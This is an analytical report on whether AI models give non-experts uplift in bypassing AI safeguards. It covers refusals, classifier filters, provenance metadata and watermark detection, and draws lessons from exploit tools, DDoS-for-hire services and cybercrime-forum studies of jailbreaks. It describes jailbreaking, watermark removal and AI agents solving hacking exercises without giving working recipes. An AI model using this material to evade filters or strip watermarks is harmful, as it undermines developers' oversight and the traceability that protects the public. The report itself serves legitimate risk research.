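# How far AI models help non-experts get past AI safeguards

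## Safeguards, non-experts and uplift

A safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into or around an AI system to prevent misuse or make its output traceable. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an image generator may attach a record of origin to each picture. A bypass is any act that makes a safeguard fail. Devising one has usually required some knowledge of statistics, programming or the model itself, which a language model can in principle supply to people who lack it. Determining how far this happens in practice requires defining "it failed", "non-expert" and "AI helped", because each has several meanings.

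### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers usually combine several protections, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report. They train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, and use watermarks and provenance tags to help people reconstruct incidents.

AI models are trained to refuse requests for dangerous instructions or harmful work. When this fails, the user sees at once, because the model answers, though a novice is poorly placed to judge whether the answer is any good. The developer finds out only by examining the conversation or hearing about it. Refusals can also slow a user down without stopping the work. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of AI help with hacking exercises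 that they ran at the research organisation RAND. Half of the participants who had AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can catch harmful exchanges that the model's own refusals let through. Bypassing either the refusals or the filter is also called a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of filters on the company's Claude models cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The newer version runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reduces the extra computing to about 1%. Anthropic's evidence that it works comes largely from red-teaming, in which people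 attack a system to test it. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many different questions. These results cover only the attacks the testers thought of. A filter doesn't flag the exchanges it misses, so outside a test the user is again likely to be the first to know that a jailbreak worked.

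Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file that records how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits an image computes a hash, a short numerical fingerprint of the content, adds it to the note with details of the image's origin, and signs the note with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and the hash, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the note. This makes tampering easy to detect but does little to prevent someone from removing the note, which C2PA acknowledges is possible. Ordinary file handling can also remove it by accident. A viewer who finds no note cannot tell whether the file lost one or never had one. As a partial remedy, the standard lets software use a watermark or a stored fingerprint to find a copy of the lost note.

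A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself, which a detector program can find, usually with a secret key. Google's SynthID watermarks images, and Claude's text now carries a watermark too. These marks let someone establish later that a machine probably helped produce the content. European law has pushed companies towards using them. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the marking duties of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Signing the code is voluntary. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, interprets the code as asking for signed metadata, an imperceptible watermark and a free way for the public to check for both.

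Of the four, a watermark's failure is the hardest to see, since the text reads the same with or without the mark. Only someone who can run the detector can check, and according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic currently limits access to its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and some business customers. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a watermark without the key by applying a published test for hidden marks to a Claude model that Anthropic states is watermarked. None of the first ten configurations detected anything. A redesigned test did find a shift in word choice, but the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Outsiders who cannot establish that a mark is present also cannot establish that it has gone, even if they claim to have removed it themselves.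 If a mark has been removed, even the holder of the key learns only that the detector found no mark, which is also the normal result for human-written text.

### How a watermark detector decides

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. A model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking model instead uses a secret key and the few words before the gap. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check how often the word choices in the text agree with it.

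The simplest scheme to analyse is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. At each step the preceding word seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model leans towards green. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A writer who knows nothing of the split lands on green about half the time, as if tossing a coin. If *G* of *T* words are green, the detector computes

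z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

An unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text of that length with 130 matches is 4.2 standard deviations above chance, which an unmarked text would reach by luck once or twice in 100,000 cases. A 20-word text with 13 matches has the same match rate of 65%, but chance gives 10 matches with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it is only 1.3 standard deviations above chance. Over one in eight unmarked texts of that length would have 13 or more matches by luck. The surplus of matches grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random spread grows only with its square root, so the same habit of word choice is near-conclusive evidence in a page but close to worthless in a sentence.

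A more lenient threshold doesn't help much either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set theirs at 4 standard deviations, for a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, a 200-word text needs roughly 128 matches to be flagged. A 20-word text needs 19, which it will almost never reach if its words match 65% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 standard deviations would catch more watermarked snippets, but it would also wrongly flag one human writer in eight.

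A detector needs much more text when each word carries a weaker signal. At a threshold of 4, it needs 16 words if every word matches, 45 if 80% match, 178 if 65% match, and 1,600 if 55% match. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives the same rule for detectors that judge writing style without a watermark. It shows that the required length rises with the inverse square of the signal per word, and that tuning the threshold cannot compensate for a weak signal.

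Some texts carry little watermark signal however long they are. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the key can't affect the choice of word. Computer code and lightly proofread text have the same problem. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, watermarked passages of 200 tokens averaged about 160 matches, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mainly predictable ones, typically ones the model had memorised from human writing. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that false alarms were more frequent in practice than this simple score predicts.

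Deployed schemes are more elaborate. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's text watermark draws on. The model proposes several candidate words, the key and the last four tokens determine a set of random scores for each, and the candidates are compared in knockout rounds until one is left. The published experiments generally used 30 rounds. With two candidates per match, the method leaves the model's average word frequencies unchanged, and a live comparison over nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini showed no loss of quality. The detector then checks whether the words of a text have a suspiciously high total score. *TextSeal* (2026) converts that total into the same kind of z-score as in the example above, partly because the alternative detector for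 SynthID-Text doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, and a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation. Detection still depends on the length of the text and how freely the model could choose its words. A demonstration that someone has "removed" a watermark from a short or factual passage is therefore weak evidence, since the detector might have found nothing in the original passage.

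### Four stages of an attack

Someone first has to find a weakness, meaning a condition that makes the safeguard fail. Someone then has to build a method from it that works more than once. Packaging turns the method into software that others can use without understanding it, and running means using it on a real target. One person may do the first three steps, while thousands of others do only the last. In security slang, an attacker who depends on such packaged tools is a script kiddie.

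A language model can help at any of these stages. It can look for flaws, write and debug code, turn a rough script into a usable program, or explain an error message. Whether this help produces more attackers depends on which stage was stopping people. Suppose a weakness is public but no packaged tool exists, and a novice has a 90% chance of understanding the weakness, a 2% chance of building a method from it, and a 90% chance of running the method once it works. If the chances are independent, the novice succeeds 1.6% of the time. Perfect help with understanding raises that to 1.8%, while perfect help with building raises it to 81%. If a good tool is already in circulation, the novice can skip the building stage, so help with building adds almost nothing. Help that speeds up an expert's search for weaknesses also adds few attackers until someone packages the result.

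The RAND trial is a real example of AI helping at the wrong stage for an attacker. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions of each exercise, an effect they call onboarding. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Those participants had chatbots from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of security. Script kiddies once had to wait for a skilled programmer to prepare the code, but an agent can now write it on demand. The exercises had no active defenders, and some people would still struggle to install the agent,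 so the result is better evidence of which stages AI can now help with than of how many people will use it.

### Non-experts, baselines and uplift

Here, a non-expert, or novice, is someone who could not build the bypass unaided. Published studies define the term differently. For a study of novices on biology tasks, Scale AI recruited people with science backgrounds and programming experience as well as people from the humanities. Some of these recruits had evaluated language models before. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to someone who is not a subject-matter expert for weapons of mass destruction, and to someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking for cyberattacks. A finding about one of these groups may not hold for another.

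Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI assistance and a stated baseline, which is what the same person could do without the AI, using search engines, forums and existing tools. Organisations define the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND has counted any gain in human performance as uplift, that the UK's AI Security Institute has reserved the word for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The paper proposes a fixed wording for claims of uplift, which would name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison and the period.

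Researchers express uplift as a difference or a ratio. If a share *p₀* of people succeed without AI and a share *p₁* succeed with it, the difference is *p₁ − p₀* and the ratio is *p₁ / p₀*. A rise from 1% to 3% is a difference of two percentage points and a ratio of 3, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of 20 points and a ratio of 1.5. The difference is more useful for counting new attackers, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, although AI may also change how many people try. The ratio is useful for measuring changes in speed, but it becomes very large when the baseline is near zero and is undefined when the baseline is zero.

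In the RAND trial, AI raised completion of the easiest exercise by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These speed gains were not statistically significant, and they compare only people who finished, who may have differed between the groups with and without AI. AI can also provide no uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, or about four people compared with five.

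*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 from one earlier study and 4.16 from another, next to trials that report no ratio at all. Setting such figures side by side says little unless the baselines match. Suppose that 60 of 100 novices manage some bypass with a model's help:

| What the comparison group may use | Successes without AI | Difference | Ratio |
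|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 100 | 55 points | 12 |
| Search engines and forums | 30 of 100 | 30 points | 2 |
| A free packaged tool | 60 of 100 | 0 points | 1 |

The model's contribution is the same in every row. Some developers write the stricter comparison into their rules. The framework quoted above, for example, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", though it does not specify how much is enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline, and it distinguishes between a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to hit better-defended victims.

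AI can also shift the baseline. If an expert uses a model to write a removal tool and posts it online, novices who download the tool don't need a model. A trial that lets both groups use the tool would then find no uplift, even though AI had increased the number of potential attackers by helping the expert write it.

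## What packaged exploit tools did to the number of attackers

Computer security has had packaged tools for more than twenty years, so its records should show what happens when attacks no longer require skill. The best-known tool is Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, or vulnerability, in software. Many security professionals expected Metasploit to turn script kiddies, unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools, into a serious threat. The data partly support this, since flaws with public exploit code attract far more attacks. But more attacks do not necessarily mean more attackers, and the best evidence that packaging brought in large numbers of unskilled people comes from websites that carry out attacks for a fee.

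### Metasploit and "HD Moore's Law"

HD Moore released the first version of Metasploit in October 2003, with 11 exploits, while working at a small firm that tested clients' security by attacking their systems. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that the typical published exploit was useless for professional work at the time. Its author had usually written it for one set-up and left out the information users needed to adapt it. Metasploit's developers rewrote exploits to a common design, so that a user could pick one, attach a payload (the code that runs once the exploit has worked) and launch it without having to build or package it. Moore sums up experienced exploit writers' response to version 2.0, in April 2004, as "this is a crappy script kiddie tool".

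In 2011 the security specialist Josh Corman summed up the worry about such tools as "HD Moore's Law": "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit" (quoted in Rich 2013, *Shattered Windows*). Rich adds that newly published exploits became Metasploit modules very quickly, sometimes within hours. *Security Ostriches and Disintermediation*, a Dark Reading column written soon after Corman's post, described the fear that anyone could now launch exploits by pointing and clicking, which had previously required real skill or the money for a commercial tool such as Core Impact.

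Corman's law is about the power of casual attackers. It could hold even if their number never changed, provided the same people could now break into better-defended machines. The column advises defenders to run Metasploit against their own networks before someone else does, which also makes sense however many script kiddies there are. Neither Rich nor Dark Reading gives figures for the number of attackers before and after Metasploit.

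### Four years of honeypot traffic

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for script kiddies in real traffic. They used almost four years of records from Leurré.com, a network of honeypots at about 50 sites in 30 countries, with three internet addresses monitored at each site. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost anyone who connects to one is scanning or attacking. The traffic didn't show who was behind an attack, so the researchers looked for traces left by Metasploit, assuming that script kiddies would be using it.

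The researchers first ran the exploits in one version of Metasploit against a laboratory honeypot, which gave them about 4,000 sample recordings. They then compared these with about 150,000 clusters in the Leurré.com database. A cluster is a group of attacking addresses that behaved in nearly the same way towards a site, and so probably ran the same tool. About 19,000 clusters matched, and one exploit alone matched 3,287. These counts were far too high because unrelated tools can approach a machine in the same way. The researchers therefore kept only the clusters whose activity was concentrated around the date when Metasploit first published the matching exploit, which left 700.

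Activity in those 700 clusters peaked one day after release and had largely faded a day or two later. Some attacks even came shortly before the official release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected script kiddies' use of a new exploit to climb for some days as word spread from the few who noticed it first, then slowly decline. They concluded that the users were well organised, watched for new releases and immediately tried each one across the whole internet, probably from networks of hijacked machines.

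The first filter undermines part of this conclusion. It kept a cluster only if its busiest day fell within five days of the release. An exploit that spread by word of mouth and peaked in its third week would have been excluded, so the absence of a slow curve isn't evidence against slow spread. The fast users do seem to be real, though. If busiest days had fallen at random over the four years, only about 140 of the 19,000 clusters would have peaked in the 11-day window around the release, but 700 did. The filter also doesn't account for the sharp peak within that window on the day after release.

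The researchers applied two further filters, but neither fully resolves the objection. The second allowed for old exploits becoming popular again whenever a new version of Metasploit appeared, and it found about 1,300 more clusters. Like the first, it excluded slow spread, because the busiest day still had to fall within five days of a release. It also allowed more chance matches, since a cluster could match any of up to seven release dates. By the same rough calculation, as many as 960 clusters could have passed by luck. Its two tallest peaks each came from a single exploit, one of which had appeared at only two honeypot sites.

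The third filter dropped the rule about the busiest day and required only that a cluster first appear within two days of a release. This is a better test because it would include clusters that started small and grew for weeks. It added 80 clusters, and their combined activity again showed a burst just after release. But every cluster that passed had to contain at least one attack in those few days, so some burst was guaranteed. An exploit that amateurs first picked up a week after release would still have been excluded. A more convincing test would plot all activity from exploits with distinctive traces, without filtering by date. That might have been possible, since 49 of the 132 exploits matched three clusters or fewer.

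Honeypots are also poorly suited to finding amateurs. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier acknowledge that theirs probably caught only very wide scans of the internet. A teenager who attacks a school's server or a rival's website never touches a decoy. Even with all the releases overlaid, the combined curve stays below 500 attacking sources on any day, and a source is an internet address, of which one person with hijacked machines may control hundreds. The study shows that some capable people used Metasploit very quickly, which corrects the idea that it was only a toy for beginners, but it can't show how many beginners there were.

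### Public exploit code and the volume of attacks

The seventh volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, published in 2021, used a much larger dataset, covering 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the analysis and supplied much of the data. The security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks its devices had detected.

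Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. About one in five vulnerabilities with public code therefore saw recorded attacks, compared with about one in forty of the rest. But attackers did not depend on public code, since the researchers knew of none for about two thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities.

Exploited vulnerabilities with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations, which implies roughly two and a half times as much activity per affected organisation. Some flaws are so easy to exploit that attackers don't need published code, which blurs the comparison. Cyentia Institute therefore repeated it for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, and the gap widened to nearly 30 times.

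Exploitation also ran 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the software maker's patch than when the patch came first. The previous volume had put the shift at 47 days, and Cyentia Institute warns readers not to dwell on either number, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening and a longer study gives a larger average. The direction of the shift looks more solid. Faster detection doesn't seem to explain it. Public code could help security companies write detection rules and so notice attacks sooner, but those rules appeared later when code preceded the patch, and less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation fell on the day a rule came into use. Defenders also took longer to fix flaws when the code came first, 63 days on average against 53.

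None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Suppose that 100 people each make 10 attempts on a flaw, or 1,000 in all. If one of them automates the attack and makes another 14,000 attempts, the total rises fifteenfold, but there are still 100 attackers. If 1,400 newcomers each make 10 attempts instead, there are 1,500 attackers, but a sensor would record the same total. The sixfold spread across organisations could also have either cause, since an automated scan reaches more organisations than a person working by hand. Cyentia Institute leans towards automation as the explanation. It describes attackers "scouring the internet with automated tools" without being choosy about the software they hit, and says that public code makes it cheaper to exploit flaws at scale.

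The 15-fold figure also doesn't show that public exploit code causes attacks. Security researchers prefer to write exploits for widely used software, and attackers prefer to attack it, so a flaw in a popular product would tend to have both public code and many attacks even if the code didn't cause the attacks. Cyentia Institute charts how widely organisations use each vendor's products against the amount of exploitation, but it doesn't adjust the 15-fold figure for popularity. It calls the link between code and exploitation across vendors "fairly loose". Adobe's products were by far the most likely to be exploited, while Drupal's and Apple's had the largest shares of flaws with public code. A researcher may also publish an exploit because attacks have already begun.

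The popularity problem affects the timing result less, because that result compares only flaws with public code. But the flaws whose code appears before the patch may include many that attackers had already found. I expect some real effect to remain after correcting for these problems, but its size could be well below 15.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Attackers don't take up most new exploits, even if public code makes attacking much easier. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier findings that attackers on the web concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. It also cites a 2015 study by Mitra and Ransbotham in which untimely disclosure of flaws did not seem to raise the volume of attacks. The paper's explanation is that attackers who already have a working exploit have little reason to put in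 the effort a new one takes.

The model describes mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value machines and mostly take their methods from a shared pool. Suppose that an exploit works on a share *θ* of *N* machines, and that owners patch them at a rate *λ*. After a time *t*, *Nθe*^(−*λt*) machines are still vulnerable. If owners patch 90% of them every six months, a million vulnerable machines shrink to 100,000 after six months and 10,000 after a year. The attacker's income shrinks too, but keeping an old exploit running costs almost nothing, so it stays worthwhile for a long time. For an attacker who plans one update ahead, the best moment to bring in a new exploit is

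T* = (1/δ) × log( C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ) )

Here *C* is the cost of building the new exploit, *r* is the revenue from each compromised machine, and *M* is the number of extra machines the exploit would open up. The discount rate *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less if it reaches many new machines.

A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, because the first could already attack all of them. *M* is then zero, and the wait for the new exploit depends only on its cost, the revenue and the attacker's discount rate, *δ*. Cutting the cost tenfold shortens the wait by 2.3/*δ*, which is 230 days at a discount rate of 1% a day. Cheaper development therefore speeds up the turnover of exploits, but the model takes the attackers as given and does not predict how many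 people become attackers.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, covering up to three years each. From this they built about 2.3 million records, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on similar machines. The model predicts that the later attack will usually exploit the same flaw again, sometimes a flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. Repeats of the same flaw dominated in every category of software, but the rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins and was unclear for servers. The next attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only about 800 days after the first, and in about 20% of cases attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

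Allodi and colleagues found one exception, in Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two different flaws in the same version. The public exploit for one was largely a rearrangement of the exploit for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, and the model allows for a second exploit in that case. One pair of flaws is weak evidence, but it is directly relevant to language models, which are good at this kind of rewriting.

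The model may also explain why attackers in the honeypot data acted quickly while those in Symantec's data waited. A Metasploit module comes ready to use, so its users have almost no development work to do and no reason to wait. Trying a free module for a day is also quite different from building a business on it.

The statistical model explains only roughly 10% of the variation in the number of attacked machines. Allodi and colleagues also concede that other explanations could produce the same pattern. Perhaps only a handful of people have the skill to write reliable exploits, and they have no time to write more. If a shortage of skill is the limit, an AI model that supplies it should produce more exploits and perhaps more attackers. If attackers are simply content with the exploits they have, the same AI model will change little until those exploits stop working. Allodi and colleagues think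 attackers are content, because many sellers in underground markets offer different, long-lived exploits, but their data can't identify individual attackers or exploit writers.

### DDoS-for-hire: attacks without skill

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a server or an internet connection with traffic until it stops responding. Services known as booters or stressers sell these attacks by subscription, often under the pretence of testing the customer's own network. The customer needs only an account and some money, not an exploit or any machines. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) gives a typical price of $10 to $20 a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that most attacks last five to ten minutes and are too weak to bring down major sites, but they can cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Teenagers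 have used booters to disrupt online exams and to knock opponents out of video games.

The customer databases of these services come closer to a count of attackers than anything in the Metasploit literature. A leaked database from vDOS, a booter allegedly run by two men, held entries for tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks. Collier and colleagues also describe Titaniumstresser, whose operator pleaded guilty at 19. He had carried out 594 attacks himself, while his service had reportedly carried out 1.7 million for its customers, nearly 3,000 times as many.

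More recent figures are larger. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports an expert estimate that NightmareStresser, a booter the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000 users. An international police operation in April 2026 targeted 75,000 users and drew on seized data covering more than three million accounts, according to *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Account totals can overstate the number of attackers, because one customer may open several accounts, especially after a ban or a seizure, and some people who register never order an attack.

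Most of these customers do seem to lack skill. In Hackread's *Operation PowerOFF*, Europol describes them as people "with little technical knowledge" who follow step-by-step tutorials. Visitors to booter sites were also less careful than experienced criminals would be. The 2025 study logged more than 20 million visits to the warning pages that replaced dozens of booter sites seized by police in 2022 and 2023. Very few visitors had hidden their location, according to the research team's own summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, and almost none used the anonymity network Tor.

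Booter customers were also easy to deter. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, and that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

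Nobody counted unskilled DDoS attackers before booters existed, so there is no baseline for measuring the increase. Some customers might have found a free tool instead, but people who need a website to do everything for them would mostly have achieved little alone, and they probably couldn't have launched millions of attacks. The pattern is close to the reverse of Corman's law, with a great many new attackers who each have very little power.

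Attackers who depend on suppliers are disrupted when those suppliers shut down, but not for long. In December 2022, police seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters (services that sell DDoS attacks), about half of those then operating. The number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but under new names that attracted 80–90% fewer visits. Smaller services took over much of the business. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. Closing a marketplace has sometimes reduced attacks for longer. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut its booter section and banned booter adverts in 2016.

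### What carries over to AI safeguards

A published method and a usable service have very different effects on the number of attackers, and this lesson applies most directly to AI safeguards. Most public exploit code led to no recorded attacks, while booters drew customers who could not have written such code themselves. A research paper that describes how to defeat a watermark should therefore add few attackers, while a website that removes the watermark from an uploaded file could add many. Forum users' preference for ready-made scripts over learning to write their own supports the same conclusion.

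Language models complicate this because an agent can now build the tool on request, as Sperisen and colleagues showed with their hacking exercises. In the work-averse model, this sharply lowers *C*, but a person with a working jailbreak still has no reason to ask for another. If that model is right, AI-built bypasses should become common mainly after developers have blocked the existing ones.

Old exploits keep working because many separate owners have to install each patch. Cyentia Institute found that organisations took about 900 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Linux and SAP software, against about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products, which often update automatically. Rich argued in 2013 that a cloud service has almost no time to react to a new exploit but can then patch all its users at once. The developer of a hosted chatbot can likewise change a filter for everyone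 in a day, so a packaged jailbreak saved by thousands of people may stop working for all of them at the same time.

Comparing AI safeguards to software makes them look easier to fix than they are. A software patch usually removes a specific error, whereas a revised filter or a retrained refusal makes a type of request less likely to succeed and may miss a reworded version. Developers can't update the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so those copies resemble servers that nobody will ever patch.

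Watermarks have a similar problem even when the developer keeps the model to itself. An old exploit stops working on a server once the owner installs the patch. A developer that learns of a watermark remover can change the mark in future outputs, but the remover still works on images and texts already in circulation. The developer also can't restore the mark to stripped copies it doesn't control, though a stored fingerprint may still identify some of them.

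The tools also differ in whether users can tell if they worked. A booter's customer can see the target go offline, but many users of a watermark remover have no detector to check the result with, so a remover that does nothing could still collect thousands of users. Its download count would measure how many people wanted to remove a watermark, not how many succeeded.

Researchers will also have less data on watermark removal than they had on exploits. Symantec, Fortinet and the honeypot network could record attacks because each one reached a monitored machine. People remove watermarks on their own computers or through a website that offers the service, where no sensor records it. Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to study because every attempt passes through the developer's systems under some account. A developer could use those records to estimate how many people try and how many succeed,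 which none of the exploit datasets allows. It would still have to work out how many accounts belong to the same person and which successful jailbreaks its own filters missed.

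## What low-skill offenders do with chatbots

Low-skill hackers have long gone to cybercrime forums for tools and advice, so the forums' archives should show whether chatbots have changed what beginners can do. The largest study of these archives found that beginners got little from AI coding tools. But AI companies' threat reports describe people with few technical skills selling ransomware and breaking into hundreds of firewalls. Both can be true, because the forums mostly record ordinary users while the companies publish their most striking cases. Neither source shows what the same people would have achieved without AI.

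### The CrimeBB study

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it), and collected every thread with at least one matching post. This produced 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

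That total overstates the interest in AI, because it includes any thread that used the word "model" even once. The researchers also used software to group the threads by subject. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and none of the 11 drew more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts are probably too low, because the software left 43.7% of threads on six boards devoted to AI without a topic.

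Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random, chose another 300 from across the topics, and took the remaining 2,603 from those a language model had classified as about vibe coding or "vibe hacking". One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model flagged 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. That count would have been the most useful for judging uplift, but the model's detailed labels were almost all wrong, and Hughes and colleagues didn't use them. Their conclusions about beginners therefore rest on close reading, and they can't say what share of beginners tried AI and failed.

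They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. If they drew both samples in the same way, matching threads appeared about four times as fast in the last seven months as in the previous three years, though the archive may also have grown. They read only 575 threads from this later period, so they have the least evidence for the months when the most capable models were available.

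### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures and look for early signs of each. In one, "vibercrime", offenders occasionally use chatbots for coding and routine administration. Skilled offenders work somewhat faster, although they have to check the code. The barrier to entry falls, and newcomers offer a glut of poor services that run on code they don't understand. The business stays much the same, with specialists selling tools and services to each other.

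In the most extreme scenario, the "stand-alone complex", AI agents automate most of a gang's work, and someone packages the result as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run. The buyer would need no more skill than the customer of a DDoS-for-hire site, so this scenario would probably add far more attackers than vibercrime would.

The forums showed faint signs of both agent-run cybercrime and vibercrime, in which AI coding help is expected to lower the barrier to entry. Users almost never discussed using agents to run botnets (networks of hijacked machines) or DDoS services, and nobody seemed to be selling such automation. Vibercrime is the closer match because AI coding help has become routine, but the forums did not show the expected fall in the barrier to entry.

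### What forum users got from AI

Most of the people who praised AI coding tools could already program, and they mostly used the tools for ordinary software, often in a day job or a hobby. One user had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others warned that a user who can't read the code won't know which part has broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI mainly replaced looking up error messages and consulting cheat sheets. They add that people are bad at estimating their own productivity, so even skilled users' reports of saving time need some caution.

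Low-skill users still did better with ready-made scripts for crime itself. Other members sell these scripts, or give them away once they become much less effective. The researchers found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware. When one user posted a method for using an AI model to disguise malware, another replied that it would give defenders little work.

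Beginners did show great interest in "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and trained for crime. WormGPT is the best known. Most of the discussion consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future, and Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned much or built working tools with these products. The apparent developers of one service, which closed after a short time, admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers altered all quotations slightly to protect the users.)

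Part of the explanation is that many newcomers want to belong to a community of hackers as much as they want the knowledge, and a chatbot can't offer that. One forum user who objected to machine-written posts wrote, "I come here for human interaction". But a forum is a poor place to test this idea. Someone who is content to learn alone from a chatbot has no reason to join, so forum members are bound to value company more than beginners in general do.

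AI made more difference where offenders already relied on volume. They used it to generate text for spam websites, run social media bots and produce messages and pictures for romance scams. Even there, many schemes needed a lot of manual editing and brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to legitimate chatbots.

### Whether safeguards slowed forum users down

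Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that guardrails (refusals and filters) make large-scale misuse by beginners harder. Early jailbreaks of the main chatbots often worked, but after late 2024, users complained that new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many users turned to open models they could run themselves, where an old jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers.

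The complaints have other possible explanations. People with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it private, since posting it helps the developer find and block it. The jailbreaks on an open forum may therefore be the ones that stop working soonest. Ordinary programming help needs no jailbreak, so refusals may have had little effect on the coding that forum users found most useful. Still, the finding is more credible because the researchers are openly sceptical of the AI industry and say that such a finding may seem surprising in a critical paper.

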